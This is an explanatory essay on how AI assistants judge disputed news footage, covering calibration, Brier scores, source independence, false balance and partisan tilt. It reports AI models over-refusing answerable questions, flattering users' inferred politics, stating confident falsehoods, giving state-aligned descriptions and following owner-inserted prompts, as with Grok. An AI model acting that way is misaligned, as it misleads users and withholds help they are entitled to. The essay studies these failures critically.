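The last cause is pressure to answer. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news topics 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), companies had given chatbots web access that year and made them decline fewer questions. Both changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some prompts, but gave them more chances to repeat something false. Columbia Journalism Review noticed a similar trade-off with photos,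 where "deep research" settings produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones. Yu and colleagues' system often stopped after finding a matching video, before working out what someone had changed.

Tests that count a refusal as a failure can add to the pressure to answer. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive. Declining for that reason deserves criticism, but a score that treats refusing like endorsing a falsehood would also penalise an assistant for admitting that it can't identify a clip.

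Even Grok has sometimes admitted uncertainty. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, a post viewed more than four million times claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies to people who asked about the claim and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify it.

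## Calibrated uncertainty about footage

A good answer expresses as much doubt as the evidence warrants. Grok was right to say that it couldn't verify the claim about Qaani, but the same reply about the Glasgow fire would have been poor, because a matching BBC video could establish where the clip came from. Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude include *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If an assistant states 80% confidence in each of 100 claims about videos, about 80 should be true.

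A calibrated assistant claims as much confidence as its record justifies, so claiming too little is an error just as claiming too much is. If an assistant says it is 60% sure of answers that it gets right 95% of the time, users will ignore answers worth trusting. Words such as "possibly" or "reportedly" inform the user only if the assistant varies them with the evidence.

Refusing to answer is sometimes correct, although a refusal includes no probability that could be checked for calibration. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on questions about visual evidence, counts abstaining as correct when the evidence is missing, ambiguous or contradictory, including when several answers are equally defensible. This does not justify refusing when an earlier copy of the clip is online, because the assistant could have found it.

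An assistant can also be well calibrated and still be useless. If about half the posts people ask about are true, as Grok's verdicts suggested, an assistant that rated every post "50% likely to be true" would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell true posts from false ones.

### The cost of blanket hedging

The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to separate true claims from false ones. For each claim it is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if false. An assistant's overall score is the average across many claims, and lower is better.

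An assistant that always says 50% has a squared error of 0.25 on every claim, whether the claim is true or false. A calibrated assistant that says 90% is right nine times in ten, with an error of 0.01 each time, and wrong once, with an error of 0.81, so its average error is 0.09. Hedging every answer at 50% therefore produces nearly three times the average error of an assistant that can reach a calibrated 90%.

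The score also rewards honesty about confidence. If a claim has a probability q of being true, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects how uncertain the question is, and the assistant's wording can't change it. The first term is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. If q is 90% and the assistant says 60%, its expected score doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. If q is 70% and the assistant says 99%, its expected score is about 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Because the expected score is best when p equals q, such scores are also useful as rewards in training.

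ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice text questions. Some were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and honestly said 25% each time would score 0.1875. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than the honest guesser. Several of those five answered a reasonable share of the questions correctly and lost the benefit through confident mistakes.

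The Brier score has limits as a guide to answering questions about footage. It treats errors in both directions alike, although wrongly saying that a man drew a gun may do more harm than wrongly doubting it. That difference can justify demanding stronger evidence before stating a conclusion, but it doesn't change the probability that he drew one. The score also can't be calculated without a known outcome. Investigators may eventually establish where a clip was filmed, but no later discovery will settle a purely moral question about blame.

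### What a failed search is worth

Suppose an assistant is checking whether a clip of a riot is recycled, meaning that someone has reposted old footage as new. The numbers in this example are invented. Before searching, the assistant puts the probability that the clip is recycled at 30%. It then searches for an earlier copy and finds none. If the clip were recycled, the search would miss the earlier copy 20% of the time. If the clip were new, the search would find nothing 95% of the time and return a false match the other 5%.

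Among 1,000 such clips, 300 would be recycled and 700 new. The search would find no earlier copy for 60 of the recycled clips and 665 of the new ones. So 60 of the 725 clips without a match would be recycled, and finding no match lowers the probability that a clip is recycled from 30% to about 8%.

The result depends heavily on how well the search tool covers the platform where the old copy might be. If the clip first appeared on a messaging app that the tool barely indexes, the search might miss 80% of recycled clips instead of 20%. Finding no match would then lower the probability that the clip is recycled only from 30% to about 27%, so the search would provide almost no evidence. The best text-based search in Yu and colleagues' test missed 40% of source videos, a miss rate that would lower the probability to about 15%. An assistant that reports "no earlier copy found" should therefore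 say where it looked.

A failed search can't show that the clip is authentic, because a newly generated fake has no earlier copy either. Suppose 100 of the 700 clips that aren't recycled are AI-generated. The search would find no match for 95 of those 100, so the probability that the clip is AI-generated rises from 10% to about 13%. The probability that it is both real and new rises from 60% to about 79%. Someone who hears only that the clip is probably not recycled might overestimate that probability at 92%.

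### Ten outlets repeating one statement

The same method shows why the number of news reports can mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a police force would claim self-defence 90% of the time when its officer had acted in self-defence and 60% of the time when he hadn't. If an assistant starts at 50%, the police statement should raise its estimate to 60%. Ten news outlets then report the statement. An assistant that treated them as ten independent sources would raise its estimate to 98%. The estimate should stay at 60%, because all ten would have reported the statement whether or not it was true.

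People make this mistake too. In four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports came from one primary source as when they came from several, even just after saying that agreement between independent sources was more believable. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* found a limit to this effect in two experiments that imitated social media. People gave similar weight to repeated and independent sources when they had seen only a few claims, but gave more weight to independent sources as the number of claims grew. Someone who has seen three headlines about a shooting may therefore be easier to mislead than someone who has followed the story all day.

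To count independent sources, an assistant has to trace each report back to whoever saw, recorded or measured the event. Phrases such as "police said" are often a sign that reports share a source. Ten posts quoting the family's lawyer count as one source. An outlet that also interviewed a bystander or obtained another recording adds new evidence. Two bystanders who discussed the event before speaking to reporters are only partly independent, since one may have influenced the other's memory.

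### When an official body is a party to the dispute

*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), the rules the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for American intelligence analysts, calls for describing a source's access, motivation and possible bias. After a shooting, a police force usually has excellent access because it holds the radio logs, the officers' reports and any body-camera footage. If one of its own officers fired, it also has a motive to defend that officer.

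Some parts of a police statement deserve more trust than others. The time the force gives for the emergency call is probably reliable, because it comes from a record and the force rarely gains by changing it. The force's claim that a dead driver meant to kill someone deserves much less trust, because it helps justify the shooting and no log records what the driver intended.

Recent American cases show that quick official accounts can be wrong. *DHS was quick to defend fatal ICE shootings in January* (Gainor and Choi, 2026) reports that DHS claimed both Renee Good and Alex Pretti had been trying to kill law enforcement officers. Reason's *A federal indictment charges an ICE officer with lying about a shooting* (2026) describes another shooting, in which DHS accepted an account that video and physical evidence immediately contradicted. An indictment is only an accusation, and Reason's article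 is openly hostile to the department. Cases like these can't show how often official accounts are wrong, because journalists have less reason to revisit the ones that prove accurate. An assistant also shouldn't treat an official denial as evidence of guilt. In the invented example, the self-defence claim still made self-defence slightly more likely.

An official account should outweigh a partial clip when it relies on evidence that the clip lacks and that other people can check. For example, a ten-second video might show officers tackling a man who appears to have done nothing. If the police release continuous body-camera footage of him stabbing someone a minute earlier, their account of why they tackled him is better supported than the impression the clip gives. If they only say that such footage exists, their account deserves less weight. An admission that damages the force's own case deserves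 more weight than a denial, as it would from any partisan. But an official statement shouldn't override what the clip clearly shows, such as which way a car moved.

Confirmation from another agency helps most when that agency has its own evidence. Evans and Bitonel (2026) report in *Austin ICE shooting* that Austin police released body-camera footage and a cellphone video after an ICE shooting in the city on 20 September 2026. Recordings from a second agency are stronger evidence than another statement from the agency whose officer fired. Local police may still have reasons to protect or embarrass federal agents, so an assistant should check whether the police released the whole recording.

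### Putting confidence into words

An assistant should state a separate level of confidence for each of the five questions, because one percentage for the whole clip would be meaningless.

ODNI gives analysts seven terms for probability, each with a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
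| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Readers who see only a probability word often take it to mean something different from what the writer intended. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people eight sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities they thought the writer meant in each. When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ranges by an average of 32%. Printing the numbers in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the overlap to 66%. With a link to the scale or a pop-up, the overlap was only about 40%, partly because around half the readers never used them.

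*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* cites a later experiment with 1,202 people that used a NATO probability scale. Readers understood numerical ranges, with or without words beside them, better than words alone. An assistant should therefore include the numerical range in its answer.

Readers err in both directions when they interpret probabilities, so choosing stronger or weaker words would not solve the problem. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that readers tend to take high probabilities too low and low ones too high. Wintle and colleagues found the same at the ends of the scale, but not for "likely" and "unlikely", which readers took to mean 73% and 29% on average. Both figures are further from 50% than the middle of the official range for each word. Readers also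 disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely", so "this clip is likely to be new" is probably clearer than "this clip is unlikely to be old".

The scale has been criticized by one of the analysts it was written for, who has written and edited thousands of assessments. Writing in The Cipher Brief, the analyst says only a tiny percentage of them used the scale, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. Much of that objection concerns quick emails and phone calls. A chatbot can add a probability range without extra work, though it should avoid figures such as 83% that suggest a calculation nobody has made.

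A probability also doesn't show how strong the evidence and reasoning behind it are. ODNI rates these with a separate *confidence level*, such as low or high, and forbids analysts to put it in the same sentence as a probability. In a hypothetical example from National Intelligence University, an analyst can sensibly say that an invasion will "probably" happen and then report moderate confidence in that judgement. It makes no sense to say that the invasion will "almost certainly" happen and then report low confidence, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. An assistant might say that a clip is likely to show last night's protest (55–80%), then add in a new sentence that its confidence is low because it has found only one copy.

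The assistant should also date its answer and state what would change it. *Federal agent accused of picking up evidence at Border Patrol shooting scene* (Gliha, December 2026) describes newly released footage from a shooting scene in January, in which a Portland police officer confronts a federal agent accused of picking up a live round. An assistant could not have used that footage in January, and someone who finds its old answer needs to know when it was written.

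An answer about the invented riot clip might contain the following judgements, assuming that the assistant has also compared the street with photographs:

| Question | Answer at 9 p.m. on 5 December | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the clip recycled? | Very unlikely (5–20%) | An earlier upload |
| Did AI generate it? | Very unlikely (5–20%) | A valid AI watermark, or a recording from another camera |
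| Is this the street in the caption? | Almost certainly (95–99%) | A mismatch with recent photos |
| Who pushed first? | Unknown, because a bus blocks the view | Another angle |
| Was the police response lawful? | No official finding yet | A court ruling |

The two "very unlikely" answers correspond to the 8% and 13% calculated above. Together they leave a 79% probability that the clip is real and new, which is only "likely" on ODNI's scale. An assistant therefore shouldn't call the clip "very likely genuine" just because each risk is small. "Unknown" is a better answer about the push than "roughly even chance", which could suggest that the assistant had weighed evidence on both sides.

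### Whether models' confidence matches their accuracy

If the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, ranges in brackets could make bad judgements look rigorous. Studies since 2025 have found large differences between models, but none of the studies below used contested political footage.

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked models to state their confidence in answers about images and videos. It measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. On the hardest video task, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate, at 42% and 41%, but o3's stated confidence was off by an average of 9 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 55. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether to believe it when it says it is sure. Both models are now old, but the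 comparison shows that difficult video doesn't inevitably make a model poorly calibrated.

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested whether a model's confidence falls when it receives less of a video. He gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions with up to 18 frames each, then repeated them with six. The error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, and average confidence fell by about three points, so confidence roughly followed accuracy. Ortiz takes the median stated confidence, which was 90% both times, as evidence that the model doesn't know when it lacks information. That conclusion is too strong, because calibrated confidence should match accuracy, not the share of frames the model receives. The risk of overconfidence is greater when the answer depends on a brief moment between frames.

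The most current evidence comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*. They wrote 1,721 questions about 598 silent clips of everyday activities. Some clips settled the question, some contained only clues to the answer, and others showed nothing relevant. The right responses were a firm answer, a guess worded as a guess, and a refusal. The researchers first asked each question plainly, then asked it again with an instruction that allowed all three responses. The table shows how often two recent models responded correctly:

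| Evidence in the clip | GPT-6.1 Terra, plain | GPT-6.1 Terra, instructed | Gemini 3.8 Flash, plain | Gemini 3.8 Flash, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the question | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Contains only clues | 3% | 50% | 2% | 24% |
| Nothing relevant | 48% | 78% | 39% | 86% |

When a clip contained only clues, both models usually reached the answer the clues supported but stated it as fact, so a user could not tell whether the model had detected something in the video or inferred it. The instruction helped a great deal, which suggests that companies could improve their assistants' answers without waiting for better vision. But it also made Gemini refuse 35% of the questions for which it had useful clues. Training can make this side effect worse. A smaller model trained to refuse whenever the evidence was incomplete refused 92% of the questions with clues and 16% of those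 the video answered.

The wording of a question also mattered. When asked plainly, GPT-6.1 Terra accepted a false premise 47% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 41%. Someone who asks what an officer did "after she hit him" treats the disputed contact as fact. All ten models in the study were less likely to refuse unanswerable questions about why something happened than other unanswerable ones, and people often ask why in political disputes.

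AI models are particularly weak at judging whether a video shows contact. People who watch a video with the moment of a kick cut out often remember seeing the kick if the next shot implies it. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this experiment for AI models, using 20 edited videos and asking whether the version the model received included a frame showing the contact. The models were right 50% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 80% for people. The sample is small and the models are not the newest, but a model with this weakness could report that a car struck a man because he stumbled afterwards, even if no frame it received showed the car touching him.

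A model's confidence can also be accurate on average but have little to do with the clip in question. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied small open models answering questions about still images. They replaced a model's written description of the image with a different one and measured whether the model's confidence changed. In a model trained for calibration, confidence hardly changed in 82% to 90% of cases. It also did not reliably fall after the model produced "wait" or "let me recheck". Such a model could learn that it is right about 80% of the time on a type of question and report 80% regardless of what a particular image shows. Larger models may behave differently, but a user should still ask which visible details support the number.

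Some models rarely express uncertainty even when given the option. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026), three older open models could answer "I cannot determine this from the video" to 129 questions about a television series. They chose that answer between 0% and 11.6% of the time, although even the model that chose it most often got half of its other answers wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models answering text questions stated an average confidence of 88%, and that they were more overconfident on harder questions. If the same is true of video, assistants will be most overconfident about the unclear clips that people argue over.

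*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) measures a model's confidence by combining its internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning. On three sets of claims, this measure was better calibrated than the confidence the models stated. A user can try a rough version by asking the same question in several new conversations. If the answers conflict, as Grok's did about the fake airport video, none of them deserves much confidence. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the answers may all rely on the same caption.

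## Balance, false balance and partisan capture

An assistant can be well calibrated overall and still favour one political side. Suppose it states 80% confidence in 100 claims that help the left and 100 that help the right. If 70 of the claims that help the left and 90 of those that help the right prove true, its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its stated confidence. But it was overconfident in the claims that help the left and underconfident in those that help the right. *Even-handedness* means applying the same standard of evidence and the same care to each side, whether that leads the assistant to present both sides or to say that one of them is wrong.

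### When both sides belong in the answer

Whether the police should have cleared protesters from a road depends partly on how to weigh the right to protest against other people's right to use the road. More footage would not settle that, so an assistant can fairly set out both positions.

Presenting both accounts is also accurate when the evidence leaves a factual question open, such as whether Renee Good's car touched Jonathan Ross. But that question has a right answer, so if a new recording settled it, the assistant would have to stop presenting both accounts as possible.

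*False balance* means presenting two accounts as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. An example is "Some say Good ran the officer over, while others dispute this." Both halves of the sentence are true, but together they suggest a doubt that the footage doesn't support, since the officer, Ross, stayed on his feet throughout.

*Partisan capture* means that an assistant's findings of fact systematically favour one political side. For example, a captured assistant would accept police statements about shootings of left-wing protesters but ask for video when the dead protester was right-wing. One answer, such as the one Katie Miller complained about, can't establish such a pattern. Capture can also be hard to notice. If an assistant states firm conclusions when the evidence helps its favoured side and says "accounts differ" when it doesn't, each answer will look moderate on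 its own.

### How balanced reporting misleads

The best-known study of false balance is about climate news. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, took a random sample of 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. In the 340 that were relevant to whether humans contribute to warming, they found the following:

| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of articles |
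|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and purely natural ones | 52.65% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on human causes | 35.29% |
| Mostly doubts about human causes | 6.18% |
| Human causes only | 5.88% |

Boykoff and Boykoff treat the balanced articles as biased because the UN's climate panel had consistently said that humans were contributing to global warming. Coverage differed significantly from the scientific view in every year from 1990. One reason they give is that reporters often lack the time or expertise to check a claim, so they quote both sides instead. An assistant makes the same mistake if it quotes both sides of a dispute over an old clip without searching for an earlier copy.

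Boykoff and Boykoff also criticised articles for balancing mandatory action on emissions against voluntary measures. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that reporting of the science had a false-balance problem, but objects that their paper mixes scientific findings with judgements about what people ought to do. The objection is sound because research can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether to compel anyone to cut them depends partly on values.

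Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, directly tested what readers take from articles, which can't be learned by counting them. In his last experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and the percentages of an expert panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Two statements had strong support, such as one about carbon taxes that 93% of the economists accepted and 2% rejected. The other two divided the panel, such as one about the minimum wage that 38% accepted and 36% rejected. Some participants also read one comment from an economist on each side.

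The paired comments made people think the economists agreed less about the well-supported statements, but had little effect for statements on which the economists were divided. They also made people less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The exact percentages were on the same screen, so readers had the information they needed to discount the lone dissenter.

The effect was modest. In three earlier experiments with film reviews, reading the best and worst review lowered people's estimates of acclaimed films' scores by only about two to five points out of 100. The drop was largest when people had to rate each review before estimating the score. Koehler avoided subjects on which people already had strong opinions, and he measured what readers thought the experts believed, not what the readers themselves believed. Northwestern University (2022) reports a study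 in which false balance did lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change. An assistant that states a clear finding and then quotes one spokesperson from each side could therefore make readers less confident in it.

### A day-old video has no consensus

These results apply only partly to a new video. Climate scientists had a large body of research to assess, and Koehler could count the economists on each side. Nobody has a comparable count for a clip posted last night, and counting news reports is no substitute, since many may repeat one police statement.

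The effect of pairing two voices probably carries over to disputed video, since Koehler found it with both films and economics. It matters most when the evidence has already settled one claim about a clip. If an assistant has matched the footage to a 2017 upload, giving equal weight to the poster's claim that it was filmed yesterday would be false balance.

Worrying too much about false balance can also lead an assistant to endorse one side's account too early. In the first hours after a video appears, "the evidence doesn't yet show who moved first" is often the most accurate answer. The same answer could be false balance a week later if the police have released body-camera footage that shows who did. Whether an answer is falsely balanced depends on the claim and on the evidence available when the assistant answered.

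### Training data and the user's politics

A model can pick up a political lean from the text it learns from. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on unrelated topics. When ChatGPT had no information about the user, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users. This lean may come from its training text, but the company's later training could also have caused it. The questions were text, so the result does not show that ChatGPT misreports what is in a video.

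ChatGPT also adapted its answers to the politics it inferred, a form of *sycophancy*, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Sycophancy can be hard to detect in averages because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one user asks why "these thugs" attacked the police and another asks why the police attacked "these heroes", a sycophantic assistant could mislead both and still show no average lean.

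*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested whether a user's position on abortion affected answers about guns. Only Grok's answers mirrored that position. Grok's behaviour also changed between releases. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and the first follow-up. Grok 4.3, tested in July, was more willing to answer conservatives. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change.

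### An owner's instructions

A company can tilt an assistant much faster by editing its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, so it is unusually well documented, but this does not show that Grok is the worst case.

In February 2025, users noticed an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. In May, a staff member added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the instruction.

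In June 2025, after Grok said that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July xAI prompted Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Soon afterwards Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt.

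The New York Times tested these changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the prompts xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results for one factual question, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose under a May prompt but named the left under a July one. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts caused much of the tilt. But the answers did not all move in the same direction. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as saying that by 11 July more than half had moved right and about a third had moved left.

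Reading an assistant's published prompt isn't enough to rule out partisan capture. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, although The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* notes that its official prompt did not tell it to. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for the company's or Musk's instead. xAI then added an instruction to analyse questions independently. Willison also found that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was missing from the history of its published prompts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) warns that users can't see such changes and may mistake their effects for traits of the model.

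The sources an assistant searches can also affect its answers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 races, relying partly on conservative sources. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. An assistant that searches the same sources to identify a protest clip could develop a similar bias, although recommending a candidate is different from establishing a fact.

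### State-aligned descriptions in Chinese models

A government can influence models through regulation, or by controlling the text they learn from. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for signs of this in nine small open models, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 still images related to politically sensitive topics, along with altered copies of 14 famous ones, and collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English. In some trials the model received only the name of the subject. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it advanced the government's official account over the documented record. Four of the models were successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen:

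| Model | State-aligned answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

In one audit, state-aligned answers became almost seven times as common between Qwen2-VL and Qwen3.5, while refusals fell by about half. A test that counted only refusals would therefore have rated Qwen3.5 as more open. One answer described a column of tanks on a Beijing avenue as a military parade, and Qwen3.5 called a detention facility a "training center". Unlike a refusal, a fluent false description gives the user no sign that they should look elsewhere.

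Four versions are too few to establish a trend (p = 0.083), and they differed in size and design. The cause is uncertain too. Prompts in Chinese produced state-aligned answers 16.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for English, and the increase appeared in every model, including the two from outside China. Chinese-language training text could explain that. On the most sensitive images, the Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 18.4% of the time and the others 5.9%, whereas on less sensitive images the rates were 3.5% and 0.4%. Yang and colleagues take the wider gap on sensitive images as a sign of political control but acknowledge they can't prove it.

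Judging what counts as state-aligned is also difficult. Three human experts often disagreed, and the AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the true rates may be higher.

The audit did not cover video, but it found that 36.5% of answers were state-aligned when models received only a subject's name, compared with 9.8% when they received only a picture. The difference may be partly because models failed to recognise the pictures. Even so, a caption that names a sensitive event could lead a model to give an official account when the footage alone would not.

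### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order that sets political conditions on the language models the federal government buys, under two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires nonpartisan models that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

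The order binds federal agencies, and companies only through their contracts with those agencies. A company that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order does not set rules for the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue procurement guidance. The guidance had to allow for technical limits, leave companies room for different approaches and make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. It also had to let companies meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations and, where practicable, not require them to disclose model weights.

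In Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump defends the order by saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A better argument is the order's own example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in pictures. Such pictures are inaccurate whatever one's politics, and a government has good reason not to buy inaccurate tools.

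The Brennan Center (2025) argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. In *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order*, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury says that the administration labels anything it dislikes as "woke". The order's wording partly supports her criticism. Its ban on partisan judgements applies to both sides, but every ideology it names is one the administration opposes.

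The truth-seeking principle is sensible for contested footage because it calls for acknowledging uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. But enforcing it could create a conflict of interest, and the order has no safeguard against this. The Department of Homeland Security could be judging whether a company's model is truthful when the department's own officers appear in the disputed video.

The order may also affect public products indirectly. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) describes bias complaints as a business risk for AI companies. Anthropic published its political-bias scores less than four months after the order, but it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so the order can't have been the original reason for that training.

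### The swap test

One way to look for partisan capture is to swap the political identities, keep the visible conduct and the evidence the same, and check whether the finding changes. Kahan and colleagues did this with human viewers in their protest experiment.

Imagine a clip in which a line of protesters stands across a doorway. A man tries to walk through, a woman puts out her arm, and he stumbles. No signs are legible. One caption says that the protesters oppose abortion and are outside a clinic. The other says that they oppose deportations and are outside an ICE office. An assistant receives the same clip with each caption in separate conversations:

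| Question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Did the line cover the whole doorway? | No |
| Did the woman's arm touch the man? | No |
| Did she mean to stop him? | Only if there is specific evidence, such as the organisers' plan to close one of the buildings |
| Did the protesters break the law? | Possibly, because a US federal law specifically protects access to clinics |
| Was their cause just? | No, if the assistant avoids taking sides on such questions |

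Answers can vary by chance, so a tester has to repeat each version many times. If the assistant says in 80 of 100 conversations with one caption, and in 50 of 100 with the other, that the protesters blocked the doorway, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. It could plausibly explain a difference between 8 of 10 and 5 of 10. The tester can also keep the caption the same and change the politics of the person asking, to test for sycophancy.

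Passing the test doesn't show that the assistant is accurate. It would pass if it wrongly said both times that the doorway was clear, or refused to answer both times. It might also pass because it recognised a famous clip and ignored the false caption.

Using two real clips avoids invented captions but makes the comparison less exact. A left-wing march and a right-wing march will differ in crowd size, camera angle, what the police did and what happened before filming began. An assistant could reasonably find that one crowd attacked the police and the other didn't. Testers can match the clips as closely as possible and ask people from both sides which remaining differences matter.

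An assistant that treats both sides equally may also still flag more clips from one side than the other. Suppose supporters of side A and side B each post 1,000 clips, and 300 of A's and 100 of B's are miscaptioned. If the assistant catches 90% of the miscaptioned clips on each side and wrongly flags 5% of the accurate ones, it will flag 305 of A's clips and 135 of B's. To make the totals equal, it would have to overlook more of A's miscaptioned clips or wrongly flag more of B's accurate ones.

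B's supporters could still have a fair complaint. A third of the flags on B's clips would be wrong, compared with 11% of those on A's, because B posted fewer miscaptioned clips for the assistant to catch. Reducing the number of accurate clips the assistant flags is a better remedy than quotas.

### Whether trusted sources are partisan

An assistant can pass the swap test and still favour one side through the sources it trusts. It often relies on news agencies, newspapers and fact-checkers. If these lean left, a rule such as "trust major newspapers" will favour the left even when the assistant applies it equally to everyone. Musk made this kind of complaint when he criticised Grok for relying on outlets such as Rolling Stone and Media Matters.

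For many questions about footage, an assistant can rely less on an outlet's reputation by giving users evidence they can check. Someone who distrusts the BBC, for example, can still compare its video of the Glasgow fire with the clip that Grok placed in Tel Aviv. Users can also check upload dates, coordinates and complete recordings.

When the assistant has to rely on reputation, it can judge outlets by how often they have been right about claims that evidence later settled. It should also apply the swap test. If it accepts a recording from a liberal newspaper, it should accept the same recording, with the same documentation, from a conservative one. A fair standard could still lead it to trust one side's outlets more often, just as fair checking can flag one side more often.

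In Grok 4's prompt, xAI told it to look for sources that represented "all parties and stakeholders". This could help an assistant find evidence that one side had overlooked. But giving each party's sources equal weight would bring back false balance, because the number of parties to a dispute has nothing to do with which of them is right. Telling an assistant to assume that the media are biased has a similar flaw unless the assistant is equally suspicious of officials, campaigners and posts on X.

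These replies are weaker for questions that the footage can't settle. News organisations decide which shootings to investigate, which witnesses to contact and how much of a dead person's past to report. If only one side's reporters have looked into an officer's earlier conduct, every accurate source on it may come from that side. An assistant can say who did the reporting and what nobody has checked, but it can't make up for evidence that no one collected.

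## When an assistant should give a verdict

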